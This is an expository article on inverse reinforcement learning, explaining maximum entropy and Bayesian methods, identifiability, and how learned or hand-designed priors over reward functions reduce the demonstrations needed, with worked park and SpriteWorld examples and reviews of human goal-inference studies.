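# Learned priors over reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

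## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from a record of their behaviour, such as the routes taxi drivers take through a city. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and so ranks the outcomes a person might bring about. A few recorded actions usually fit many reward functions, some of them absurd. Researchers therefore add a prior, which weights reward functions by how plausible they are before the new behaviour is observed. Some researchers estimate this prior from records of other tasks.

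Economists have studied much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Most applications are far smaller, and in many the learner has only a few examples.

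### A walk across a park

A pedestrian enters a small park at a gate, A, and walks to a kiosk, B. There are two routes of equal length, one across a paved square, P, and the other across a lawn, L. These four places are the *states*. At A the pedestrian has two *actions*, going left to the paving or right to the lawn. At P or L the only action is to continue to B. The *environment dynamics* determine which state follows each action in each state. Here they are deterministic, but they would be probabilistic if ice on the paving sometimes made the pedestrian slide onto the lawn.

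A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, either deterministic, such as "at A, turn left", or random, such as "at A, toss a coin". The *reward function* gives each state a number (in some versions, each pair of state and action). If L earns −1, B earns 5 and the other squares earn nothing, the paved walk totals 5 and the lawn walk 4, so the best policy turns left. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. At γ = 0.9 the kiosk, two steps from the gate, is worth 4.05 instead of 5. Because the walk is short, γ is 1 from here on. The states, actions, transitions, reward function and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

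Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem, IRL, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the usual formal version, which Arora and Doshi (2018) give in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner knows everything about the decision process except the reward. It also has a set of demonstrations (also called trajectories), which record states and actions but not rewards, and it must find the reward that best explains them.

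Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward rather than copying the policy, on the grounds that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Alexander, 2018, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient). If the park is rearranged, the policy "at A, turn left" may lead into a hedge, but a dislike of wet grass still applies. This advantage depends on recovering the right reward, and Ng and Russell saw at once that behaviour often isn't enough to identify it.

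Their assumption of optimal behaviour causes two problems even in this park. First, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any walk. Second, if the pedestrian takes the paving on four days out of five, every reward that fits must rate P and L equal, because an optimal agent mixes two routes only when they are worth exactly the same. The inferred reward therefore misses this person's preference for the paving, which an ordinary observer would have noticed.

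### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced strict optimality with a graded version. Write τ for a trajectory and R(τ) for its total reward. Their model makes better trajectories more likely without making worse ones impossible:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over every possible trajectory, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's odds by e, about 2.7. The method is called maximum entropy because, of the many distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions.

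Fitting the model means finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises the loss −log p(τ), averaged over demonstrations. For a single trajectory this loss is log Z − R(τ). Now raise the reward of one state, s, by a tiny amount. R(τ) rises by that amount times the number of visits the demonstrator made to s. Log Z rises by that amount times the number of visits the model expects. So the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward of s, is

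(visits to s that the current reward predicts) − (visits to s in the demonstrations)

and the learner moves each reward a small step against it. Ziebart and colleagues write the same expression with the opposite sign, because they climb the log-likelihood instead of descending the loss.

In the park example, if the reward starts at zero on every square, the model predicts that half the walks use the paving, but four in five of the recorded walks do. The gradient at P is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so a step against it raises the reward of P. The gradient at L is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, so the same step lowers the reward of L. In general, the update raises the reward wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the model predicts and lowers it wherever the demonstrator goes less often. The updates stop when the predicted and recorded frequencies match, which happens once the reward of P exceeds that of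 L by about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). This recovers the preference for paving and rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which predicts an even split.

The same method works when a neural network computes the reward from an image. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) passes the difference in visit counts back through the network as an error signal. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) uses the same gradient. Most of the computation goes into the expected visits, because at each step the learner must solve for the policy that the current reward implies and then work out where that policy leads. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every path. They compute the probability of each action in one backward pass from the possible end points, then the expected visits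 in one forward pass from the start.

They tested the model on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, such as road type and kind of turn. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a rule that picks the fastest route. This is a real gain, but the conditions were favourable, since the model had only 22 weights to estimate and well over a thousand trips to estimate them from.

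Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the simple formula for environments with deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are partly random, a naive extension of the formula treats a lucky outcome almost as if the demonstrator could choose it, which makes a risky shortcut look too attractive. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, fixes this by conditioning each choice only on what the agent knows at the time.

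### Bayes' rule for rewards

The gradient delivers one reward function. It gives no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a probability for every reward function under consideration. With r for a reward function and D for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule reads

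p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

The *prior*, p(r), is how plausible r was before anyone saw D. The *likelihood*, p(D | r), is how probable the demonstrations would be if r were the true reward, and the maximum entropy model can supply it. The *posterior*, p(r | D), is how plausible r is afterwards. The denominator only makes the posterior sum to one.

Two observers watch the pedestrian. Each considers three possibilities: the pedestrian prefers paving and takes it on four walks in five, is indifferent and takes it on one in two, or prefers lawn and takes the paving on only one in five. These three make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of reward functions a learner can consider. One observer gives them equal probability. The other thinks most people do not care what they walk on, and gives 90 per cent to indifference and 5 per cent to each preference. If the pedestrian keeps taking the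 paving four times in five, each observer's belief in a preference for paving changes as follows.

| Walks seen | Even prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 5 | 72% | 13% |
| 20 | 98% | 72% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% |

After five walks, the inferred reward depends mostly on which observer's prior is used, but after fifty the choice hardly matters. However, neither observer can discover that the pedestrian takes the paving nine times in ten. That possibility is outside the hypothesis space, so its prior is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero.

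A learner can favour some rewards over others without an explicit prior. An *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well. Among the rewards that made the observed policy optimal, Ng and Russell's first algorithms looked for one that separated it as sharply as possible from other policies, with a penalty that pushed most rewards to zero. Limiting the reward to a short list of features also introduces a bias, as does the starting point of a gradient method.

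The likelihood also rests on an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. The rule that Ramachandran and Amir used assigns probability action by action, so it gives a half to the path with its own first step and a quarter to each of the others. The same demonstrations can therefore yield different posteriors. Explanations of the randomness also differ. Economists attribute a surprising choice to a private motive that day, while IRL researchers attribute it to a taste for varied behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts give every trajectory the same probability when each uses its standard form of noise.

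The practical obstacle to Bayesian IRL is computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that exact posteriors are available only in a few special cases, so researchers approximate them. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had so far worked only in fairly simple settings, such as small, discrete environments, whereas maximum entropy methods had scaled to continuous control.

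### Too few demonstrations, or the wrong environment

Suppose the observers see only five walks, all by the paving. The likelihood keeps rising however wide the gap between P and L becomes, so a learner that only maximises fit will conclude that this person would never walk on grass. Yet someone who takes the paving four times in five produces such a run about a third of the time. The problem is too little data, so more walks fix it, and well-chosen walks fix it faster. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner maintains a distribution over the rewards of mud, water and lava, computes which starting point would be most informative, and requests an expert demonstration from there.

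More walks don't help the learner infer the rewards of A and B. Every walk begins at the gate and ends at the kiosk, so a reward on either square adds the same amount to both routes and cancels out of their probabilities. The gradient with respect to these rewards is exactly zero, so they keep their initial values. A pedestrian who likes the kiosk takes each route with the same probability as one who only wants to get away from the gate. An observer who starts out thinking the liking for the kiosk is three times as probable will therefore still think so after a million walks. The degree to which unlimited demonstrations would determine the reward function is called *identifiability*.

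The difference between the two rewards would affect behaviour if a second exit opened near the gate. Someone avoiding the gate would use the new exit, while someone who likes the kiosk would still walk to B. Gleave and Toyer also sort differences between rewards by whether they can change behaviour. Some, such as a change of scale, never alter the best policy, so a learner can ignore them. Many others do alter it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

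Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a case with more room in it. An agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Perhaps a second square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Watching longer in that maze cannot decide between the two. Moving the walls can: in one rearranged maze the agent reveals that y is worth something, and in another it chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with a top reward of 10, the learner saw the agent's complete policy, which is more than any number of recorded walks would give it. With a single maze, the best method they tried still misjudged some square by more than 5. (The theorems on which rewards no experiment can separate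 belong with the question of what a prior can settle.)

The two difficulties are easy to confuse in practice, because a reward can be identifiable in principle but impossible to infer from any realistic number of observations. Suppose a third route to the park runs through a pond. Under the maximum entropy model, a pedestrian who rates the pond 5 below the paving takes that route about once in 190 walks, and one who rates it 10 below takes it about once in 27,500. Unlimited data would distinguish the two pedestrians, but five or even fifty walks that avoid the pond would barely help. Villin (2024), in slides for a machine learning conference, lists non-uniqueness with unlimited data and the efficient use of samples as separate challenges.

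A prior helps with both problems. When demonstrations are scarce, it helps choose between rewards, and later evidence can overrule it, as it did with the sceptic. When different rewards would produce the same behaviour in an environment, only the prior can favour one over another, and if it favours the wrong one, more demonstrations in that environment won't reveal the mistake.

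## Why the relevant reward functions are few

A prior can help only if plausible rewards are much rarer than conceivable ones. Xu and colleagues build their method on that premise. They write that the reward functions relevant to a particular task form a space "much smaller than the space of all possible rewards" that someone could define on raw observations. Their example is a robot moving through a home. Its errands differ, but most of them involve visiting a series of landmarks, and on all of them the robot should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people. The number of plausible rewards depends on what people are like, so it can't be calculated the way the number of conceivable rewards can.

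### Counting the rewards on one map

If there are n possible observations and a reward can take k values, there are k^n reward functions, because the reward for each observation can be any of the k values regardless of the others. The park has four squares, so with two reward levels it has 2^4 = 16 reward functions. There are 2^153,600 possible colour images of 80 by 80 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours, so there are 2^(2^153,600) two-level reward functions on such images.

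Xu and colleagues work with images of exactly this size, in a navigation world they call SpriteWorld. Each image shows a map of 400 cells covered in terrain such as grass and dirt. On the map are three sprites, small pictures of buildings and characters from the video game StarCraft. One sprite is the goal and the other two are obstacles. A walker can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells and takes at most 15 steps. To generate demonstrations, Xu and colleagues set penalties of 8 for an obstacle, 2 for a grass cell and 1 for a dirt cell. The learner sees the image and a few walks, and must infer a reward that still works when the same sprites appear in other places on a new map.

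With two levels per cell, good and bad, a single map allows 2^400 reward functions. Picking one takes 400 bits, each the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Three levels, which the costs of 8, 2 and 1 require, would take 634 bits. SpriteWorld has only 485,100 tasks, because a hundred sprites make 161,700 sets of three and each set allows three choices of goal. Picking one of these tasks takes about 19 bits.

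The information in a demonstration falls between these two figures. Each step is a choice among eight moves, worth 3 bits, so 15 steps carry at most 45 bits. (Letting walks stop early adds a fifth of a bit.) There are about 35 trillion such walks from a given starting cell, and no learner can reach more distinct conclusions than there are walks. One walk could therefore in principle pick out a task in the family, but not an arbitrary labelling of the map.

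| What there is to choose from | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level rewards on one map | 2^400 | 400 |
| Walks of 15 steps from a given cell | 8^15 | 45 |
| SpriteWorld tasks | 485,100 | 19 |
| SpriteWorld tasks, once the map is in view | 3 | 1.6 |

The 45 bits are an upper bound, and real walks carry much less. A walker heading straight for a building repeats the same move, so most steps are predictable from the ones before. Under the maximum entropy model, some of the variation is also random and carries no information about the reward. But the learner rarely needs all 19 bits. It is given the three sprites on the map, so it only has to infer which one is the goal, and a walk that ends at one of them leaves little uncertainty.

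Dividing 400 by 45 gives a lower bound of nine walks to identify an arbitrary labelling. More may be needed. Suppose all 2^400 labellings are equally plausible, and someone tells the learner the labels of the 16 cells that a walk touches. The other 384 cells are exactly as uncertain as before, because the labellings that fit the evidence split evenly on each of them. In the SpriteWorld family, by contrast, once the learner knows which building the walker is after, it can work out the value of every cell on this map and on any other map with the same sprites.

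The number of demonstrations a learner needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. If each wrong candidate has a one-in-ten chance of fitting a new demonstration, about 48,500 wrong candidates out of 485,100 remain after the first demonstration, and on average fewer than one remains after the sixth. Starting from 2^400 candidates, reaching that point takes 121 demonstrations. This assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. A random set of 485,100 labellings would need just as few demonstrations to narrow down, but it would almost certainly omit the true reward. Researchers hope to find a small set that includes it by training on other tasks.

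### What "smaller" means when rewards are continuous

When a reward can be any real number, even a narrow family contains infinitely many reward functions. In the set-theoretic sense, a line has as many points as a 400-dimensional space, so the size of a family has to be measured by something other than the number of functions in it.

One candidate for measuring the size of a set of reward functions is its *dimension*, the number of quantities needed to specify a reward in the set. Giving each SpriteWorld cell its own reward takes 400 numbers. If the reward always consists of penalties for obstacles, grass and dirt and a value for the goal, four numbers are enough once the goal sprite is known. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues similarly needed only 22 weights. Dimension can mislead, though. The rule "a cell at position x is good when sin(θx) is positive" has a single parameter, θ,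 yet if the cells are suitably placed, θ can be chosen to produce any labelling of them as good or bad.

*Description length* is the number of bits in the shortest description of a reward in some fixed language, with real numbers rounded to a chosen precision. "Go to the barracks, avoid the other two, prefer dirt" is short. A labelling made by tossing coins usually has no description much shorter than the full list of labels. There are fewer than 2^101 strings of 100 bits or less, so fewer than one in 2^299 of the labellings of a 400-cell map can have a description that short. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the language. "Barracks" is one word to a StarCraft player, but a language of pixels would need a long description of what a barracks looks like. The figure of 19 bits leaves out that description because it applies to a language that already has names for the hundred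 sprites.

*Prior mass* is the sense of "smaller" that fits Bayes' rule most directly. It measures how tightly the prior concentrates probability, without excluding any reward function. A learner might spread 99 per cent of its belief evenly over the 485,100 tasks and the last 1 per cent evenly over all 2^400 labellings. It would then need about 19 bits of evidence to establish an ordinary task and about 407 to establish an arbitrary labelling. For continuous rewards, the equivalent measure is the size of the smallest region that holds, say, 95 per cent of the probability.

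These measures can give different results for the same goal. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one grocery store's car park. Hardly anyone else has this goal, so a prior based on how often goals occur would give it almost no mass. But one sentence describes it completely, so a prior based on description length would still give it non-negligible mass.

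### Merging rewards and weighting them

A learner can also reduce the number of candidate reward functions by merging those that lead to the same behaviour. This requires no assumptions about what the person wants. In the park, an observer who only wants to predict walks can merge all reward functions that differ only in the rewards they give the gate and the kiosk.

Merging reward functions that predict the same behaviour does not reduce their number enough. If SpriteWorld's 400 cells form a 20 by 20 square and the walker starts in a corner, it can reach 256 cells in 15 steps, so the labels on the other 144 don't affect its behaviour. Merging therefore reduces the information needed to specify a reward function from 400 bits to 256, and hardly any further under the maximum entropy model, but a single walk carries at most 45 bits. The saving also depends on the starting point. A walker that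 starts in the middle can reach the whole map, and reward functions that the learner had merged then predict different walks.

The rest of the reduction has to come from weighting reward functions by plausibility, which requires the learner to assume something about the person. It treats a walker who wants to reach a building as more likely than one who likes every third cell. Nothing in the mathematics of decision processes supports that assumption. If it is wrong about a particular person, the learner will infer the wrong reward function, and with few demonstrations it may never detect the error. Whether the weighting is likely to be right depends on what people tend to want, and psychologists have some evidence on that.

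### How people guess a stranger's goal

Xu and colleagues argue that people can infer the goal of even an abstract moving figure from one or a few demonstrations because they have spent years learning how others do similar tasks. They cite *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a conference paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe that describes two experiments. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), a later article by the same three researchers, describes three.

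Baker and colleagues showed participants a dot moving through a simple maze, told them it was a member of an intelligent alien species, and asked where it was going. They then compared the answers with the output of several Bayesian models. The models share a likelihood, which assumes that the agent usually, though not always, chooses the move that puts it on roughly the shortest path to its goal. They differ in their prior over goals. One model assumes a single fixed goal, another allows the agent to switch goals after any step, and a third allows one subgoal on the way to a fixed final goal. For comparison, Baker and colleagues also tested a crude rule that uses only the agent's latest move.

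In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 clips with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was when the clip paused. Their ratings took account of routes the agent had not taken. If the agent walked round a wall with a gap in it, people rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, since an agent heading there would have used the gap. When the agent took the same path round a solid wall, they rated that goal about as likely as its neighbour. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same agent and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers.

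| Prior over goals | Judging mid-walk | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column is less impressive than it looks because even the crude rule scores 0.96. In most clips, the agent was walking towards its goal. The rule fell behind on a small set of clips in which the latest steps fit two goals equally well and only the earlier path could distinguish them.

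The last column bears more directly on reward priors. Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and that adding subgoals always improves the fit. Someone who strays a little on the way home from work may have meant to visit a shop or may just have wandered, but if they pass the same shop from several different starting points, it is probably part of the plan. Participants likewise inferred a subgoal when the detour was long, became more confident as it recurred from new starting points, and otherwise kept to the simple goal. In Bayesian terms, adding a subgoal raises the likelihood of the path but lowers the prior, and the model that weighs these against each other matched people's judgments at 0.96. Its hypothesis space is small, with at most about 18,600 possibilities, or 14 bits, if any square of the 17-by-8 grid can be the goal and any square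 can be the optional subgoal.

This gives the premise limited support. It shows that people can make a definite prediction from a handful of paths, and that a compact prior reproduces how they do it. But the experimenters supplied part of that prior by telling participants that the agents had goals and, in the first two experiments, by marking the candidate goals on the screen. The best prior also changed from one task to the next, which Baker and colleagues treat as a puzzle that a hierarchical model might solve. They describe their priors as much too simple for the full range of goals people attribute to each other. More fundamentally, the study measured what observers expect, using paths the experimenters drew. Finding out whether people's actual goals are few in kind would require collecting data on those goals.

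### Games that people invent

Davidson and colleagues did so by giving online participants free use of a simulated child's bedroom, with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture, and asking each to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. The final collection has 98 games.

A game of this kind scores a whole sequence of events, such as a ball that bounces off the wall and then lands in the bin. The maze experiments with subgoals already needed rewards that depend on the order of events, because the final goal's square should count for nothing until the agent has visited the subgoal. There are far more possible rewards on sequences than on places. Marking each of SpriteWorld's 2^45 full-length walks as good or bad would take 35 trillion bits. If people drew their goals uniformly at random from a space like that, their games would have nothing in common except by chance.

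Davidson and colleagues translated each game by hand into a short program to see what the games had in common. They adapted the programming language from a standard notation for planning problems. Every program has preferences, which describe how to play, and a scoring rule. It may also have instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game. The preferences combine predicates ("the agent holds the ball", "the ball is in the bin") with words for order in time, such as "once" and "then". For example, throwing a ball into the bin is expressed as a sequence in which the agent holds the ball, then the ball is moving and the agent is not holding it, then the ball is in the bin. An interpreter runs the program on a recording of someone playing and returns a score, so each program is an executable reward function over sequences.

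Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures in these programs. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences. The choice of objects also followed a pattern. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls or threw the laptop. Of the 126 structures, 63 appeared exactly once, making up about 12 per cent of occurrences. The Good–Turing estimate takes this share as the chance that the next item will be new, which means that roughly one structure in eight in a fresh batch of games would be one that no earlier participant had used. The estimate is rough because structures occur together in games rather than independently. A language that can build new goals from familiar parts copes much better with such data than a fixed list of known goals, which would soon fail.

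They next fitted a measure of how human-like a game is. It is a weighted sum, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) lists 89 features of the program g, such as its size, whether any of its conditions are redundant, and how closely its parts relate to each other. To learn the weights θ, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each real game by deleting a random piece and growing a random replacement. Training pushes up

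exp(f(real)) / [exp(f(real)) + sum of exp(f(damaged))]

which has the same exponential form as the maximum entropy model, with a score for games where that model has a reward for trajectories. The result is close to a learned prior over reward functions, though Davidson and colleagues did not turn it into probabilities. They used it to steer a search for new games across 2,000 niches, defined by features such as how many preferences involve throwing or stacking. The 98 human games occupied only 47 of these niches.

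As an outside check, they had a second group of people rate the games. According to a preprint with the same title (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), 100 raters produced 892 sets of ratings without knowing which games came from people. The set contained 30 games by participants, 30 that the model had generated for the same niches, and 30 generated for niches that no participant had used. On human-likeness, participants' games scored 0.20 higher than generated games from the same niches on the scale of the statistical model (standard error 0.27), so the raters could not reliably tell them apart. Participants' games scored 1.40 higher than games from the unused niches (standard error 0.28).

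The near-tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because raters agreed poorly with one another and the standard error allows a true gap of about 0.7. The larger gap is more informative. Half of the model's 2,000 games scored above the median human game on the model's own measure, and nearly all of the 2,000 were in niches with no human games. But raters found a sample from those niches less human-like and less fun to play. This supports the premise, since people do seem to keep to a small part of the space. It also suggests that a measure fitted to 98 examples locates the boundaries of that part poorly.

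The study's design favoured compact goals. Participants had to describe each game in a few text boxes and make it scorable and playable by one person in one room. Davidson and colleagues then excluded six games as unclear or under-specified and two as too complex to model. Including these eight games would not overturn the result, but they are the kind that would count against it.

These researchers have not yet used such a prior to infer anyone's goals from their behaviour, either. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals in a game where the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. There are only 36,000 possible shots, so a computer can score them all under any goal and calculate how probable a player's shots would be under that goal. The task was to pick, from a short list, the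 goal behind a set of demonstrations. The team treated every goal on the list as equally probable at the start and left a prior over goals to future work.

### Do human values compress?

The goals in bedroom games and map errands are simple, but much of what people care about looks harder to write down. People weigh safety against freedom differently when arguing about nuclear weapons than when arguing about a pandemic, and they disagree with each other and with their own earlier views. Writers on AI safety use the term "complexity of value" for the worry that a description of what humans want may have to be enormous to avoid leaving out something that matters. If so, the simplicity of goals in games doesn't show that human values are simple in general.

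The programs strengthen the objection. They are short because the language already contains "in", "on" and "holds", which a computer can check in a simulated room. A program for being a good friend would also be short in a language that contained the word "kind", but "kind" would be very hard to define. Davidson and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to write a truly abstract goal, such as wanting to do well in school, as a program at all. They suggest that a distribution over programs might work where a single program does not.

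The best reply is that human values may be complex, but the case for a learned prior depends on how much of that complexity is new in each task. Suppose the background common to many tasks takes V bits to describe, and each task takes a further t bits once the background is known. Then N tasks take V + Nt bits, or V/N + t bits per task. V can be huge as long as t is small and the learner has seen enough tasks to learn the background. In SpriteWorld, the V bits describe what a hundred sprites look like and how bad grass and obstacles are, and the t bits specify the choice of sprites and goal. For people, V would include the near-universal wish not to hurt others needlessly, which a learner should not have to rediscover from each new person. People guess each other's everyday aims well after seeing only a few actions, which would be hard to explain if t were large.

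This reply is limited because a learner picks up only the parts of V that its training tasks exercise. When someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup, the request is short because both sides take for granted that the robot should not wake the baby, break the vase or read the post on the way. If no demonstration in training involved a sleeping baby, the learner has no reason to assume it should keep quiet, and t is larger for that household than it seemed. Human observers also misread strangers, particularly those whose upbringing was unlike their own.

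These experiments support the claim that, for bounded tasks described in terms the learner already has, the plausible rewards are few enough for the learner to choose among them from a handful of demonstrations. Fetching a cup in a familiar kitchen is probably such a task, but doing well in school may not be, because two teachers watching the same pupil could reasonably write down different rewards. None of the experiments measures t for human values at large.

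## Priors chosen by the designer

The most direct way to give a learner a small set of plausible rewards is to write the set by hand. A designer can list the things a person might care about, state how large rewards tend to be, or ask for the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. Each of these restrictions acts as a prior and assumes something about the person that the demonstrations may never confirm.

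### A short list of features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A feature φ_i(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state s, such as whether a car has just hit another one. The reward is then

R(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + … + w_k φ_k(s)

The designer chooses the features, and the learner learns only their weights. In one of Abbeel and Ng's tests, an agent moves around a 128 by 128 grid, so a reward that could differ in every cell would have 16,384 unknowns. They divide the grid into 64 blocks and give every cell in a block the same reward, which leaves 64 unknowns.

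This saves demonstrations because the learner only has to match the expert on k totals, called *feature expectations*. Each total is how often a policy is expected to encounter one feature, with later encounters discounted. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected total reward is the weighted sum of these totals. A learner that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert under any weights, so it doesn't need to know which weights are right. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works in rounds. Each round finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when the margin is small. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies then comes close to the expert's totals.

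The demonstrations serve only to estimate k totals, so the number required does not depend on the number of states. To come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With 64 features, a 5 per cent risk of failure and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total, that comes to about 100,000. With a separate feature for every cell it would be about 44 million. These are worst-case figures, and in the experiments a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert. When Abbeel and Ng told the learner which blocks carried any reward (about one in ten), it needed fewer still.

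The guarantee covers only performance, since many sets of weights can lead to the same totals. In a driving simulator, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner had 15 features for the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car, and it reproduced all five styles. Its weight on collisions was −0.08 for a careful style and +0.23 for a style that hit as many cars as possible. These signs make sense, but the theory does not guarantee them.

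If the list lacks a feature that matters, the true reward is the weighted sum plus a remainder e(s) that no feature captures. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner then falls short of the expert by at most a constant times the largest remainder. The constant can be large because the same error can recur at every step, and at their discount factor of 0.99 it can reach 200. The bound is reassuring if the features miss only minor preferences, but it is of little use if they miss something rare and serious.

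Suppose the driver pulls into the right lane whenever an ambulance comes up behind, but no feature represents ambulances. The feature totals then show only that the driver spends somewhat more time in the right lane than expected. The learner can match that total by keeping right at arbitrary times and still block the ambulance. More demonstrations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the totals already match. The designer can guard against this by adding features, up to one for every state and action, but each addition reduces the saving in demonstrations.

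### How large rewards tend to be

A probability distribution can make some reward functions unlikely instead of ruling them out entirely the way a feature list does. Ramachandran and Amir propose several distributions for their Bayesian method. In all but one, each state's reward is drawn independently.

| Prior | What it expects |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Any reward within a fixed range, all equally likely |
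| Gaussian | Most rewards near zero, very large ones extremely rare |
| Laplacian | Most rewards near zero, with an occasional large one |
| Beta | Rewards near the bottom or the top of the range |
| Ising | Similar rewards in similar states |

A Gaussian prior favours rewards spread over several states more than a Laplacian prior does. Suppose two reward functions fit the demonstrations equally well, one giving a single state a reward of 4 and the other giving four states a reward of 1 each. The Laplacian prior penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, which is 4 in both cases, so it gives them equal probability. The Gaussian prior penalises the sum of the squares, which is 16 for the first and 4 for the second. With a standard deviation of 1, it makes the single large reward about 400 times less probable. The Gaussian prior is therefore a poor choice for a designer who expects the reward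 to be concentrated in one state.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Using that algorithm therefore implicitly assumes this prior.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior for planning problems, in which most states have low rewards and a few goals have high ones. But its formula is symmetric, so on average about a fifth of states have rewards in the top tenth of the range and another fifth in the bottom tenth. A problem with a single goal would need a Beta prior skewed toward low rewards.

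The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, does not treat the rewards of different states as independent. It was applied to adventure games whose states are lists of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact are neighbours, and neighbours should usually have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. In simulated dungeons, the learner's estimates were closer to the true rewards with this prior than with the uniform or Gaussian one.

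A learner with a posterior over rewards maximises expected value by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The prior therefore affects behaviour wherever the evidence does not determine that average. For example, the observer who thought a liking for the kiosk three times as probable as a dislike of the gate will always plan with a reward that gives the first a weight of three quarters and the second a weight of one quarter.

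### Rewards for states alone

Ramachandran and Amir make the reward depend only on the state to avoid overfitting. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give a stronger reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: rewards that depend on more than the state can fail when the environment changes.

The trouble comes from *shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state. Along a trajectory, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the terms cancel except at the ends and the best policy stays the same. A learner that allows rewards for actions or steps cannot distinguish the true reward from its shaped versions. One shaped version rewards the agent for doing what the expert would do, such as turning left at the gate in the park. It predicts the walks perfectly, but fails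 as a copied policy would once the gardeners swap the lawn and the paving.

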